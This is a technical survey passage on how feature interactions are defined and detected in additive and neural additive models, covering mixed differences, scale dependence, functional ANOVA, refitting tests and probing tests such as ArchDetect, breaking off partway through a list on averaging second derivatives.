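# Grouping Interacting Features in Additive Models

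## Additive models, interactions and separable features

An additive model is a statistical model that predicts by adding up contributions, one from each feature. A feature is any input to the model, such as a table column for age or blood pressure, a patch of an image, or a word. Since each contribution depends on a single feature, readers can graph it separately, which makes these models attractive in medicine, lending and other fields where people need to see how a prediction is made. However, an additive model cannot represent features that act jointly. If a drug helps only younger patients, its effect depends on the patient's age, so adding a drug term to an age term cannot reproduce it. The usual remedy is to put interacting features in a shared term and give each of the others its own term. This requires a precise definition of when features interact and when they are separable.

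### The additive model

The general form goes back to Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*. Regression models of the time mostly multiplied each feature by a coefficient and added the products. Hastie and Tibshirani put a smooth function, of no prescribed shape, in place of each product:

g(E[y | x]) = α + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here x stands for the n features, y for the outcome, E[y | x] for the average outcome among cases with those features, and α for a constant. Each function fᵢ, together with its input feature, is a component. The link function g is a fixed transformation that puts the prediction on the scale where the components add. A house price may need no transformation, but a probability does, because it has to stay between 0 and 1 while a sum of arbitrary functions can take any value. The common choice for probabilities is the log-odds, log(p/(1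 − p)), which runs from minus to plus infinity. If α is −2, a patient's age contributes +1.5 and blood pressure contributes −0.5, the log-odds are −1 and the predicted probability is about 0.27.

Each component of an additive model can be plotted alone because its effect does not depend on the other features. If xᵢ changes from a to a′ while the other features stay fixed, the prediction on the scale of the link function shifts by fᵢ(a′) − fᵢ(a) for every patient, whatever the values of the other features. One curve per feature therefore covers all cases, and the n curves plus the constant are the entire model. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) point out in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that adding a number to one component and subtracting it from another changes no prediction, so thevertical position of each curve is arbitrary. The convention, already present in Hastie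 and Tibshirani, is to shift each component so that it averages zero and adjust α to compensate.

In a neural additive model (NAM), each component is a small neural network that takes one feature as input. In *Neural Additive Models* (2020), Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues trained all the networks together by backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights. On intensive-care records, their NAMs predicted deaths with an AUC (a ranking score with a maximum of 1) of 0.830, against 0.791 for logistic regression and 0.832 for an unrestricted neural network, so the additive form barely reduced performance. The gap was larger on California house prices, where the NAM's error was 0.562 and the unrestricted network's was 0.492. That dataset locates homes by latitude and longitude, and a sum of one curve for each cannot raise the predicted price in one city without also raising it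 elsewhere at the same latitude or longitude, which may explain part of the gap.

The smallest step beyond single features is to add components that read two. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, proposed models of the form

g(E[y | x]) = Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A pair component is still easy to read as a heat map with one feature on each axis. But a hundred features make 4,950 pairs, so a fast screening method selects a small number for the model to keep. Lou and colleagues found that this model came close to the accuracy of unrestricted models on many of their datasets and sometimes beat it. They suspect that limited data explain this, because an unrestricted model can fit high-dimensional patterns but has too few examples to estimate them well.

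A component can take any number of features as input. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, write the general case as F(x) = b + Σ f_T(x_T), where the sum runs over chosen feature sets T, and they call the size of the largest set the order of the model. A standard NAM has order 1 and the pairwise model has order 2. A model with a single component that takes all the features still fits this form, but it has no additive structure.

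### When two features interact

The following three conditions on a function f and two of its features, xᵢ and xⱼ, are equivalent when the domain is rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of the features' possible values. Any of them can define an interaction.

- The effect of changing xᵢ depends on the value of xⱼ.
- The mixed difference f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′) is non-zero somewhere. Here a and a′ are values of xᵢ, b and b′ are values of xⱼ, and all other features stay fixed.
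- No way exists to write f as g + h, where g does not depend on xᵢ and h does not depend on xⱼ.

Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, state the condition on effects and the condition on sums and note that the two are equivalent. The mixed difference connects them. When xⱼ equals b, moving xᵢ from a′ to a changes the function by f(a, b) − f(a′, b). When xⱼ equals b′, the same move changes it by f(a, b′) − f(a′, b′). The mixed difference is the difference between these two changes, so it is zero everywhere exactly when the effect of xᵢ never depends on xⱼ.

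Now suppose that f = g + h as above. Since g ignores xᵢ, it has the same value at (a, b) and (a′, b), which carry opposite signs in the mixed difference, and the same happens at b′. So g cancels, and h cancels in the same way with the roles of the features swapped. In the other direction, suppose the mixed difference is zero everywhere, and pick reference values a₀ and b₀. Rearranging gives

f(a, b) = f(a₀, b) + [f(a, b₀) − f(a₀, b₀)]

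The term before the bracket does not contain a, and the bracket does not contain b. That is the required split.

This construction needs the points (a₀, b) and (a, b₀) to exist, which is why the domain is rectangular. If two 0/1 features always agree, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. On those two points x₁x₂ equals x₁, so there is no good answer to whether the features interact.

For smooth functions, the mixed difference divided by the step sizes approaches the mixed second derivative as the steps shrink. In *Function Trees*, Friedman (2024) therefore says that xⱼ and xₖ interact when the average of (∂²F/∂xⱼ∂xₖ)² is positive. For categorical features, he uses finite differences instead of derivatives.

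An example from Sorokina and colleagues shows how the pairs of one function can differ:

F(x₁, x₂, x₃) = sin(x₁ + x₂) + x₁x₃

The derivative with respect to x₁ is cos(x₁ + x₂) + x₃, which contains both x₂ and x₃, so x₁ interacts with both. The derivative with respect to x₂ is cos(x₁ + x₂), which does not contain x₃, so x₂ and x₃ do not interact. The split is visible in the formula, since sin(x₁ + x₂) does not contain x₃ and x₁x₃ does not contain x₂. Both pieces contain x₁, which the definition allows.

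Additive separability is stricter. Two disjoint sets of features are additively separable when the function is the sum of one function of the first set and one function of the second, with nothing shared. In the sine example {x₁, x₂} and {x₃} fail this test, because x₁ and x₃ interact. Friedman gives the general rule: a set separates from all the remaining features if none of its members interacts with any feature outside it. He tried his method on a simulated function of eight features,

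4 sin(πx₁) cos(πx₂) + 7x₃² + 15(x₄ + 0.4)(x₅ − 0.6)(x₆ + 0.2) + 5 sin(π(x₇ + 0.1)x₈)

which separates into {x₁, x₂}, {x₃}, {x₄, x₅, x₆} and {x₇, x₈}. From 10,000 noisy observations the method recovered that structure, and the fitted model explained 97% of the variance of the noise-free function.

Sorokina and colleagues insist that interaction and correlation are unrelated concepts, though people often confuse them and some authors have used one word for the other. Correlation describes which feature values tend to occur together in the data, while interaction is a property of the function applied to those values. Height and weight are strongly correlated, but the function height + weight contains no interaction. An interaction can also occur without correlation, as in the product of two independent coin tosses.

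Correlation between features can hide an interaction from a test. It can also make it unclear which features matter, even in a model with no interactions. Zhang and colleagues generated data in which the outcome depended additively on three features, X₁, X₅ and X₆, and a fourth feature, X₃, was closely related to X₅. A NAM with the correct three features had an error of 0.528. Replacing X₅ with X₃ gave an only slightly higher error, 0.539, but led to a different conclusion about which features matter.

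### Interactions among three or more features

Sorokina and colleagues extend the definition by way of sums. A function has no K-way interaction among K features if one can write it as a sum of at most K functions, each of which leaves out at least one of the K. If no such sum exists, the K-way interaction is there. Compare

x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ and x₁x₂x₃

Every pair of features interacts in x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, but there is no three-way interaction because each term leaves out one feature. The product x₁x₂x₃ does have a three-way interaction, because it can't be written as a sum of functions that each leave out a feature. A three-way version of the mixed difference confirms this. With each feature set to 0 or 1, it adds up the function's values at the eight corners of the cube, with a plus sign where the number of ones is odd and a minus sign where it is even. The product equals 1 at (1, 1,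 1) and 0 at the other corners, so its total is 1. The sum of pairwise products equals 3 at (1, 1, 1), 1 at each of the three corners with two ones, and 0 elsewhere, so its total is 3 − 3 = 0.

A K-way interaction cannot exist without all the lower-order interactions among the same features. Suppose x₁ and x₂ do not interact. Then f = g + h, where g leaves out x₁ and h leaves out x₂. Each function therefore leaves out one of x₁, x₂ and x₃, so there is no three-way interaction among them either. The same argument works for any subset of any K features. Sorokina and colleagues conclude that, once the interacting pairs are known, only triples in which all three pairs interact need to be tested. These triples still need a test because all three pairs can interact without a three-way interaction, as in x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃.

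### The same features on a different scale

Whether two features interact depends on the scale of the output. For positive features, the product x₁x₂ has the mixed difference (a − a′)(b − b′), which is non-zero whenever both features change. The logarithm of the product is log x₁ + log x₂, a sum with no interaction. Similarly, Lou and colleagues give the example log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃, where x₁ and x₃ do not interact because the logarithm equals 2 log x₁ + log x₃. Taking logarithms can also lower the order of an interaction. Sorokina and colleagues give x₁ raised to the power x₂ + x₃ as an example of a three-way interaction. Its logarithm is x₂ log x₁ + x₃ log x₁, which has only pairwise interactions, between x₁ and x₂ and between x₁ and x₃.

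Clinical trials that test two drugs at once meet this problem in a very concrete form. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (2023) gives one interaction formula for each of three scales. On the additive scale the formula is the mixed difference of the four response rates, p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀, with 0 meaning no interaction. The other two formulas are ratios, of risks and of odds, and there 1 means no interaction. Suppose that 10% of patients respond to neither drug, 20% to drug A alone and 30% to drug B alone. The verdict then depends on how many respond to both drugs together, and on the scale:

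| Response to both drugs | Difference in rates (none = 0) | Ratio of risks (none = 1) | Ratio of odds (none = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 27 in 55 (about 49%) | 0.09 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.56 |

Each row has an interaction on two of the scales but not on the third. An additive model with the log-odds link can reproduce only the middle row exactly.

Whether features interact also depends on the scale in the Cox model, the most familiar model in survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as death. The model sets the logarithm of the hazard, the momentary risk among those still alive, equal to a baseline plus a weighted sum of the features, so the features do not interact on that scale. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for independent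 features, the hazard itself and the probability of survival both contain interactions. A doctor who reads the model's survival curves will therefore find interactions that the modeller did not include.

Some interactions remain under any rescaling that preserves the order of the outcome's values. In genetics, *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (2026) considers a gene that raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another. An order-preserving rescaling cannot turn a rise into a fall, so the gene's effect changes sign between environments on every such scale. But the paper also finds that any non-linear rescaling of an additive trait creates interactions, which tests will detect in large enough samples.

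A claim that two features are separable is therefore incomplete without a scale. In an additive model, the link function sets the relevant scale. The scale can also be estimated from the data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of a Generalized Additive Model*, estimate the transformation along with the components, assuming that the transformation is strictly monotonic. The data then determine each component only up to a shift and a rescaling shared by all components.

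### Functional ANOVA

The definitions so far settle whether features interact, and leave open how much of a function the interaction accounts for. Functional ANOVA (the letters stand for analysis of variance) provides an answer. It writes a function as a constant, plus an effect for each feature, plus an effect for each pair, and so on up to one effect for all features together:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

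Without further conditions, a function can be split into single-feature and pair effects in infinitely many ways, because a pair effect can absorb the single-feature effects of its two features. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) shows four such decompositions of one function of two 0/1 features. All four give identical predictions, but the interaction looks like a logical AND in one and an OR in another.

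Functional ANOVA removes this freedom by requiring, for independent features, that every effect average to zero over each of its own features, whatever the values of the rest. This leaves a single solution, which one can compute starting with the constant f₀, the average of f. The effect fᵢ(xᵢ) is the average of f given xᵢ, minus f₀. The pair effect is the average of f given both features, minus their two single effects and f₀.

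Take f = x₁x₂, the logical AND, for two independent fair 0/1 features. The average is 1/4, since both features equal 1 a quarter of the time. Given x₁, the average is x₁/2, so the effect of x₁ is x₁/2 − 1/4, or (x₁ − 1/2)/2, and the effect of x₂ has the same form. What remains for the pair is x₁x₂ − x₁/2 − x₂/2 + 1/4, which factors:

x₁x₂ = 1/4 + (x₁ − 1/2)/2 + (x₂ − 1/2)/2 + (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2)

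At (1, 1) the four terms are 1/4 each and add up to 1. At the other three corners they add up to 0. The OR function has the same two single-feature effects, a constant of 3/4, and the same pair effect with a minus sign. Lengerich and colleagues therefore regard AND and OR as one kind of interaction with different surrounding terms.

When the features are independent, the variances of the effects add up to the variance of the function. In the AND example, each of the three effects has variance 1/16, so the interaction accounts for a third of the total. If the coins are biased so that each feature equals 1 nine times in ten, the interaction's share falls to about 5%, although the function is the same and its mixed difference is still 1. An interaction's share of the variance therefore depends on the data as well as the function, while whether the interaction exists depends only on the function.

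Correlated features need a stronger condition: each effect must be orthogonal to every function of fewer of its own features, so that no simpler function could capture any part of it. Statisticians have known for decades that a unique solution exists under suitable assumptions, but explicit formulas are recent. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives one for categorical features, where the solution is unique when every combination of categories has a positive probability (the rectangular domain again). *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) does the same for continuous features on a bounded box whose probability density stays above zero and below some ceiling. That paper also relates additive models to the decomposition: an ordinary additive model keeps the constant and the single-feature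 effects and drops the rest, while a pairwise model restores some of the pair effects. In the paper's experiments, the single-feature and pair effects together often captured most of the variance of a trained model's output.

Two features can interact even when their pair effect in the functional ANOVA is zero. An example is (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2)(x₃ − 1/2) for three independent fair 0/1 features. Its functional ANOVA consists of one three-way effect, and every pair effect is zero. Every pair still interacts, consistent with the rule that a three-way interaction requires all its pairs. The mixed difference in x₁ and x₂, for instance, is 1/2 when x₃ = 1 and −1/2 when x₃ = 0. The pair effect averages over x₃, so these differences cancel. A search for interacting pairs that averages over the other features would find nothing here, while one that fixes them at particular values would find all three.

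## Testing separability by refitting a restricted model

The definition of an interaction applies to a known function, but in practice people have only data. A dataset rarely contains the four cases that a mixed difference needs, such as four patients who match in everything except age and treatment. Even when it does, noise in the outcomes blurs the comparison. One way around this is to train a model that cannot combine the two features and measure how much accuracy it loses. For features xᵢ and xⱼ, the test has four steps:

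1. Train an unrestricted model F, which may combine the features in any way.
2. On the same data, train a restricted model Rᵢⱼ of the form g + h, where g does not use xᵢ and h does not use xⱼ.
3. Compare the errors of the two models on held-out data, meaning cases that played no part in the training.
4. If the restricted model's error is higher by more than a chosen threshold, conclude that the features interact. Otherwise treat them as separable.

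By definition, xᵢ and xⱼ do not interact if the function can be written as g + h. The restricted model can still use both features and combine each with all the others, so it loses accuracy only if xᵢ and xⱼ act jointly. Held-out data matter because the unrestricted model can fit the noise in its training data more closely, which would look like evidence of an interaction.

### Restricting a sum of trees

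Sorokina and colleagues based their 2008 method on this comparison. It works only with a model that can capture interactions and loses no accuracy when prevented from fitting one that doesn't exist, and few models can do both.

A single decision tree is unsuitable for this test because preventing two features from interacting can also prevent the tree from modeling their separate effects. A tree splits the data on one feature at a time and predicts the average outcome at the end of each branch, so two features can interact only if they appear on the same branch. We could therefore rule out an interaction between xᵢ and xⱼ by forbidding any branch from using both. Suppose the outcome is 2A + B, where A and B are independent fair 0/1 features that do not interact. The tree splits on A first because A has the larger effect. Every branch then already uses A, so the tree cannot use B anywhere.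 Its error is 45% of the outcome's standard deviation, while an unrestricted tree makes no error, so the test would falsely indicate a strong interaction. Averaging many such trees hardly helps, since most of them would also split on A first.

A sum of trees avoids the problem, because one tree can use A and another can use B. Sorokina and colleagues used Additive Groves, which trains each tree on what the other trees leave unexplained. The trees start very small, and the algorithm retrains them in turn while gradually letting them grow. It repeats this on 100 random resamples of the data and averages the results. In the restricted model, no single tree can use both xᵢ and xⱼ. Each time the algorithm trains a tree, it builds one candidate without xᵢ and one without xⱼ, and keeps whichever predicts better on cases left out of the resample. The trees without xᵢ add up to g and the rest add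 up to h. Testing a K-way interaction takes K candidates per tree instead of two.

The strength of an interaction is the loss of accuracy in standardized units:

Iᵢⱼ = stRMSE(Rᵢⱼ) − stRMSE(F)

Here stRMSE is the root mean squared error divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. The paper prints the formula with the two terms reversed, but its threshold and plots make sense only in the order given here. To set the threshold, Sorokina and colleagues trained the unrestricted model ten times with different random seeds. They counted an interaction as real if its strength exceeded three standard deviations of those ten errors. They trained each restricted model once.

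They tried the method on a synthetic function of ten features, one of which (x₆) has no effect:

π^(x₁x₂) √(2x₃) − sin⁻¹(x₄) + log(x₃ + x₅) − (x₉/x₁₀) √(x₇/x₈) − x₂x₇

The training, validation and test sets had 1,000 points each. A preliminary selection step removed x₆ and also x₈, which had almost no influence, leaving 28 pairs to test. Eight of those pairs interact in the formula. The test detected five of them clearly and a sixth, x₉ with x₁₀, barely above the threshold. It missed x₃ with x₅ and x₇ with x₁₀, where x₅ and x₁₀ vary only between 0.6 and 1, so their effects are hard to detect. All 20 non-interacting pairs fell below the threshold. The only three features with all three pairs above the threshold were x₁, x₂ and x₃, and a further test correctly detected a three-way interaction among them.

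Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, later ran Additive Groves on ten synthetic functions, including this one. On this function, with ten times as much training data, it ranked every interacting pair above every non-interacting pair. Its average AUC over the ten functions was 0.87. They attribute its lowest AUCs, 0.64 and 0.67, to the limited capacity of trees. AUC measures only how well the pairs are ranked, so these results do not test the threshold.

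On real data, Sorokina and colleagues found a strong interaction between latitude and longitude in California house prices, which supports the suspicion that location explains part of the neural additive model's gap there. They also found that year, latitude and longitude interacted in sightings of House Finches in the north-eastern United States. This was unexpected, because the effect of location on bird numbers should not change much from year to year. An eye disease had spread slowly across the region during the decade the data covered, reducing the population in different places at different times.

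The test can find interactions even in data that barely support prediction. Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues studied prairie birds in *Detecting and Interpreting Variable Interactions in Observational Ornithology Data* (2009), using models that were only 2–5% better than predicting the average. For Horned Larks, which avoid woodland, they found that woodland along rivers reduced numbers less where there were many roads. The strength of this interaction was 0.00163, above the threshold of 0.00085. For Lark Buntings, elevation interacted with the density of shrub edges, but the strength was 0.00037 against a threshold of 0.00032, so close that different random seeds might have reversed the result. Strengths can be slightly negative when there is no interaction. A clearly negative strength is a sign of badly chosen model settings, and Sorokina and colleagues advise using at least six trees,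 preferably eight, so that the restricted model has enough separate parts.

### The separability matrix

Neural networks do not suit this test as they stand, because every layer mixes all the features. Sorokina and colleagues noted in 2008 that restricting a deep network would mean splitting it into subnetworks. Chen and Ye (2022), in *Generalized Gloves of Neural Additive Models*, do just that. Their restricted model consists of two networks, one that takes every feature except xᵢ and one that takes every feature except xⱼ, and its output is the sum of the two. They compare it with a single network that takes all the features, and record the results in a separability matrix A:

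- Aᵢᵢ is the accuracy of the full network, so all the diagonal entries are the same.
- Aᵢⱼ, for i ≠ j, is the accuracy of g(all but xᵢ) + h(all but xⱼ).

Features xᵢ and xⱼ count as separable if |Aᵢᵢ − Aᵢⱼ| < ε. Because the test uses the absolute value, a restricted model that beats the full network's accuracy by more than ε would also count as evidence of an interaction, although only a loss of accuracy should.

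Because the two networks' inputs overlap heavily, the user doesn't have to guess the groups in advance. If the features divide into two additively separable sets, one containing xᵢ and the other xⱼ, then h can model the part with xᵢ and g the part with xⱼ, whatever the sets are. Chen and Ye also state the converse, that if xᵢ and xⱼ pass the test, the features must divide into two such sets, but this is not true in general. In the earlier example, sin(x₁ + x₂) + x₁x₃, the features x₂ and x₃ pass the test, yet both must be in the same set as x₁. Each test therefore applies to only one pair, and the groups depend on the results for all pairs.

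Chen and Ye give no numerical rule for ε. They describe it as a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that depends on the user. A company looking for mispriced houses might choose a very small ε, while a researcher studying how the housing market works might accept a larger one to get a simpler model. ε sets how large a loss of accuracy the user will accept, whereas the tree method's threshold of three standard deviations is meant to establish whether a loss is real. With enough data, a loss can pass that test and still be too small to matter.

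The threshold ε has to be larger than the variation between training runs. Two runs of the same network give slightly different models because the starting weights are random, so Aᵢᵢ − Aᵢⱼ includes the chance variation of two runs as well as the effect of the restriction. If ε is smaller than this variation, many of the decisions about which pairs are separable will be due to chance. Chen and Ye report one value per entry and don't report the spread between runs. On their bankruptcy data, the full network's AUC is 0.908 in one table and 0.913 in another, perhaps because the tables use different held-out cases. That 0.005 gap is as large as the loss for one of the pairs they treat as separable, though the pair they treat as interacting lost 0.032. Averaging several runs per entry would make such comparisons more reliable, but training time would increase in proportion to the number of runs.

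### The number of refits

Testing every pair of p features requires p(p − 1)/2 restricted models, or 45 for ten features. With Additive Groves, each model is an average of 100 sums of trees. Tsang and colleagues called the method "very computationally expensive" and ran it only once per function when they tested for higher-order interactions. Testing for higher-order interactions can require many more models. In a simulation of a robot arm with eight joints, Sorokina and colleagues found that six joints all interacted, and they ran 42 higher-order tests in addition to the 28 pairwise tests.

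Chen and Ye reduce the number of pairs to test by first identifying features with linear effects and excluding them. Of 34 financial ratios, three features remained, which reduced the number of pairs from 561 to three. But this selection also requires refitting, and in the worst case it takes about as many training runs as it was meant to save.

*iLOCO* (Little, Zheng and Allen, 2025) uses a related score that removes features instead of forbidding their combination. It adds the increase in error from dropping xⱼ to the increase from dropping xₖ, then subtracts the increase from dropping both. If the features contribute separately and are independent, the two individual increases add up to the joint increase, and the score is zero. If the outcome is the product of two independent features that are each 1 or −1, neither feature helps predict it alone. Dropping either one therefore raises the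 error by 1, as does dropping both, and the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A faster version trains thousands of small models on random subsets of rows and features, and estimates the error without a given pair by averaging the small models trained without that pair. With 10,000 rows and 500 features, this took 194 seconds, compared with 5,481 seconds for separate refits.

Testing more pairs also produces more false alarms. Suppose the errors are normally distributed across runs, with the same variance for restricted and unrestricted models. Then a threshold of three standard deviations, estimated from ten runs, wrongly flags just under 1% of the pairs that do not interact. This hardly matters for 28 pairs, but among the 4,950 pairs of a hundred features it would produce more than 40 false interactions.

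In *Beyond Interaction Scores*, Gao and Sun (2026) generated data with 50 features and three interacting pairs. The version of iLOCO that refits for every pair returned 399 pairs, and most of the false ones joined two features with no effect on the outcome. The score for such a pair compares four separately trained models, which differ a little by chance. The method's confidence intervals allow for noise in the test cases but not for these differences. More refits can in principle measure the chance variation, but Gao and Sun calculate that a standard procedure for limiting false discoveries would need about 63,000 refits to confirm three interactions among 50 features, which would take five days on their hardware.

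Their own method trains two models on separate parts of the data and infers the interactions from the models' predictions instead of refitting for each pair. It keeps a pair only if the second model reproduces the pattern found in the first, and if the reproduced part is large enough to matter, which means at least 2% of the spread of the predictions. It returned exactly the three true pairs in 19 of 20 runs. The drawback is that it trains each model on only a third of the data, because it reserves another third for the comparison.

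### Correlated features

The test can miss an interaction entirely when features are correlated. Suppose the outcome is x₁x₂ and a third feature, x₃, is a copy of x₂. The restricted model for x₁ and x₂ can use x₁x₃ instead, so it loses no accuracy. Likewise, the restricted model for x₁ and x₃ can use x₁x₂. Both pairs therefore pass as separable, and the results show no interaction. A near-copy of x₂ has almost the same effect.

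Two correlated features can also hide their own interaction. If x₁ = x₂ in all the data, no amount of it can tell x₁x₂ from x₁², which depends on one feature. Weaker correlations hide part of the interaction. Take an outcome of exactly x₁x₂, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The best sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂ is a constant plus (x₁² + x₂²) · ρ/(1 + ρ²). Its standardized error, which is also the strength of the interaction since the unrestricted error is zero, works out to

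(1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²)

For the same function, this is 1 when the features are uncorrelated, 0.60 when their correlation is 0.5, and 0.10 when it is 0.9.

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, point out that a model can imitate a curved effect of one feature by combining that feature with others highly correlated with it. An accurate model may therefore contain interactions that the true function lacks. The restricted-model test has an advantage here because the restricted model can fit the curve directly, without losing accuracy.

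Matuschek and Kliegl (2015), in *On the Ambiguity of Interaction and Nonlinear Main Effects*, use a survey of 7,748 young Americans to test whether the mother's and father's education interact in their effect on how many years of schooling the child expects to complete. The parents' education levels had a correlation of 0.67. With a straight-line effect for each parent, the estimated interaction was positive and highly significant. Adding squared terms made it negative and still significant. When they allowed each parent's effect to be any smooth curve, and looked for an interaction only in what the curves left unexplained, they found none. But this procedure is biased towards finding no interaction. In a simulation with a true interaction coefficient of 1, it gave an estimate of about 0.45. Matuschek and Kliegl conclude that statistics alone cannot resolve the ambiguity, and that researchers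 need an experiment in which they vary the features independently.

The test can mislead when some combinations of feature values are missing from the data, which can happen even if the features are not strongly correlated. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, give an example from credit scoring with two features, the number of payments more than 60 days late and the number 30 to 59 days late. The true probability of default is 0.35 for a person with one of each and 0.40 for a person with two payments more than 60 days late. If the data contain nobody with one of each, an additive model can fit every case perfectly and still predict 0.50 for that combination. The features would pass the test, but the model would predict a higher risk for one long and one short delay than for two long ones. Chen and Ye therefore require the restricted model to respect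 such known orderings and match the accuracy of the full model.

The usual remedy for near-copies is to remove them before testing. Chen and Ye dropped features from their bankruptcy data until no two had a correlation above 0.95 or below −0.95, which cut 64 features to 34. Checking pairs this way misses redundancy that involves three or more features. In the Uighur texts that Matuschek and Kliegl also studied, the length of a word is the length of its root plus the length of its suffixes. Word length and suffix length have a correlation of only about 0.7, yet any two of the three lengths determine the third. A restricted model that cannot combine root length with suffix length can therefore still recover their interaction by combining one of them with word length.

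Sorokina and colleagues use a stricter method, backward elimination. It removes features one at a time and keeps a feature only if the error rises by more than three standard deviations without it. This removes the redundant word length, but it can also remove features that matter. When they added noise to their synthetic data, elimination kept only five features and dropped x₉, so they never tested its interaction with x₇. In the prairie study, a quick screening followed by elimination reduced 763 features to eight for the best-predicted species and to one or two for the worst-predicted.

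The result also depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the features. If two columns are identical, it removes whichever it tries first, so the same data can yield an interaction between x₁ and x₂ on one run and between x₁ and x₃ on the next. Sorokina and colleagues suggest protecting the features that the analyst most wants to test. The iLOCO score can help find redundant features, because it turns strongly negative when two important features can replace each other. Dropping either one barely raises the prediction error, but dropping both raises it a lot. However, if the two features also interact, the positive and negative contributions can cancel, making the pair look separable.

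## Testing separability by probing a trained model

Refitting requires at least one extra model for every pair of features. Training a single unrestricted model and examining it afterwards takes less computation. A trained model returns a prediction for any input, so we can calculate a mixed difference directly, without searching the data for four matching patients. But the result describes the model, which may have learned the wrong function. Cui, Marttinen and Kaski (2020), in *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks*, distinguish this modelling error from detection error, where the test gives a wrong result for the function the model learned, and a better test reduces only the latter.

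### Mixed differences from a baseline

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, designed a detector called ArchDetect, which looks for the interactions behind a single prediction. It takes the model, the case to explain and a neutral baseline, such as a blank in place of each word or an image with every pixel at zero. Let a and b be the actual values of xᵢ and xⱼ, and a′ and b′ their baseline values. The score for the pair is the squared mixed difference, adjusted for the distance between the values:

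ωᵢⱼ = [(f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′)) / (|a − a′| · |b − b′|)]²

For text and images, both distances count as 1. The context is the values of all the other features. ArchDetect calculates ωᵢⱼ in two contexts, one where the other features have their actual values and one where they have their baseline values, and averages the results.

As an example, take the phrase "not bad" and suppose that a sentiment model gives the following scores on the log-odds scale, where positive numbers mean a favourable review:

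| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| not bad | 1.0 |
| (blank) bad | −2.0 |
| not (blank) | −0.5 |
| (blank) (blank) | 0.0 |

If the words acted separately, "not bad" would score −2.5. It scores 1.0, so the mixed difference is 3.5 and ω is 12.25. A two-word phrase has no other words, so both contexts give the same result. In "this movie was not bad", one context keeps "this movie was" and the other blanks it out.

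Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, gave that longer sentence to two real models and measured the interactions with their own method. DistilBERT, a pre-trained language model, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A convolutional network trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. Most of its interactions were negative, including the one between "movie" and "not".

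A phrase can have a positive mixed difference and still be unfavourable. For example, "bad" and "awful" can have one because together they lower the score by less than the sum of their separate effects. Working out what a detected group contributes to the prediction is a separate step. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) adds that a negative interaction score can mean either that two features substitute for each other or that one switches the other off.

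ArchDetect needs relatively few predictions because different pairs of features share most of them. It uses the model's output for the actual case, for the baseline, and for each of these with one or two features switched. For p ≥ 5 features, that makes p² + p + 2 predictions, or 422 for a sentence of 20 words. A complete test would have to try 2¹⁸ = 262,144 contexts for every pair.

Squaring before averaging keeps interactions of opposite sign from cancelling, so ArchDetect finds all three interacting pairs in the earlier example (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2)(x₃ − 1/2).

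Testing in only two contexts can still miss interactions among four or more features. In x₁x₂(1 − x₃)(1 − x₄), where every actual value is 1 and every baseline value is 0, all six pairs interact, but ArchDetect finds only x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄. The other four pairs interact only when one of the two remaining features has its actual value and the other has its baseline value. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu assume that such mixtures create no interactions of their own. This is reasonable for blank words, which carry no meaning, but less so for a table column whose baseline is an ordinary value. In their experiments on a text model and an image model, adding contexts beyond the first two changed the list of top pairs little.

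ArchDetect was also compared with other detectors on four synthetic functions of 40 features. It had an AUC of 1.0 on all four, while the others scored between 0.48 and 0.56 on three of them, which is close to guessing. But the interactions in those three functions were chosen to suit ArchDetect's two contexts, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well it detects other kinds of interaction.

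A score of zero also applies only to the values compared. The function max(x₁ + x₂, 0) is additive when both features are positive, so comparing the values 1 and 2 gives a mixed difference of zero, but comparing −1 and 1 gives 2. Describing the whole model therefore means repeating the test on many cases.

### Second derivatives

For smooth functions, the second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ can replace the mixed difference and needs no baseline. The second derivatives for all pairs form the Hessian matrix, which standard neural-network software can compute with about one backward pass per feature.

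The savings in computing time are largest when there are many features. Janizek and colleagues estimated that analysing 1,000 cases with 500 features would take 1,000 hours using a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index, which averages mixed differences over many contexts. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) favours a Hessian-based score for the same reason.

A second derivative describes a single point, so a test of the whole model has to combine many of them. Cui and colleagues compare three ways to average them over the data:

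- The mean of the absolute values picks up an interaction wherever it occurs. It also accumulates the model's small errors, which leads to false interactions.
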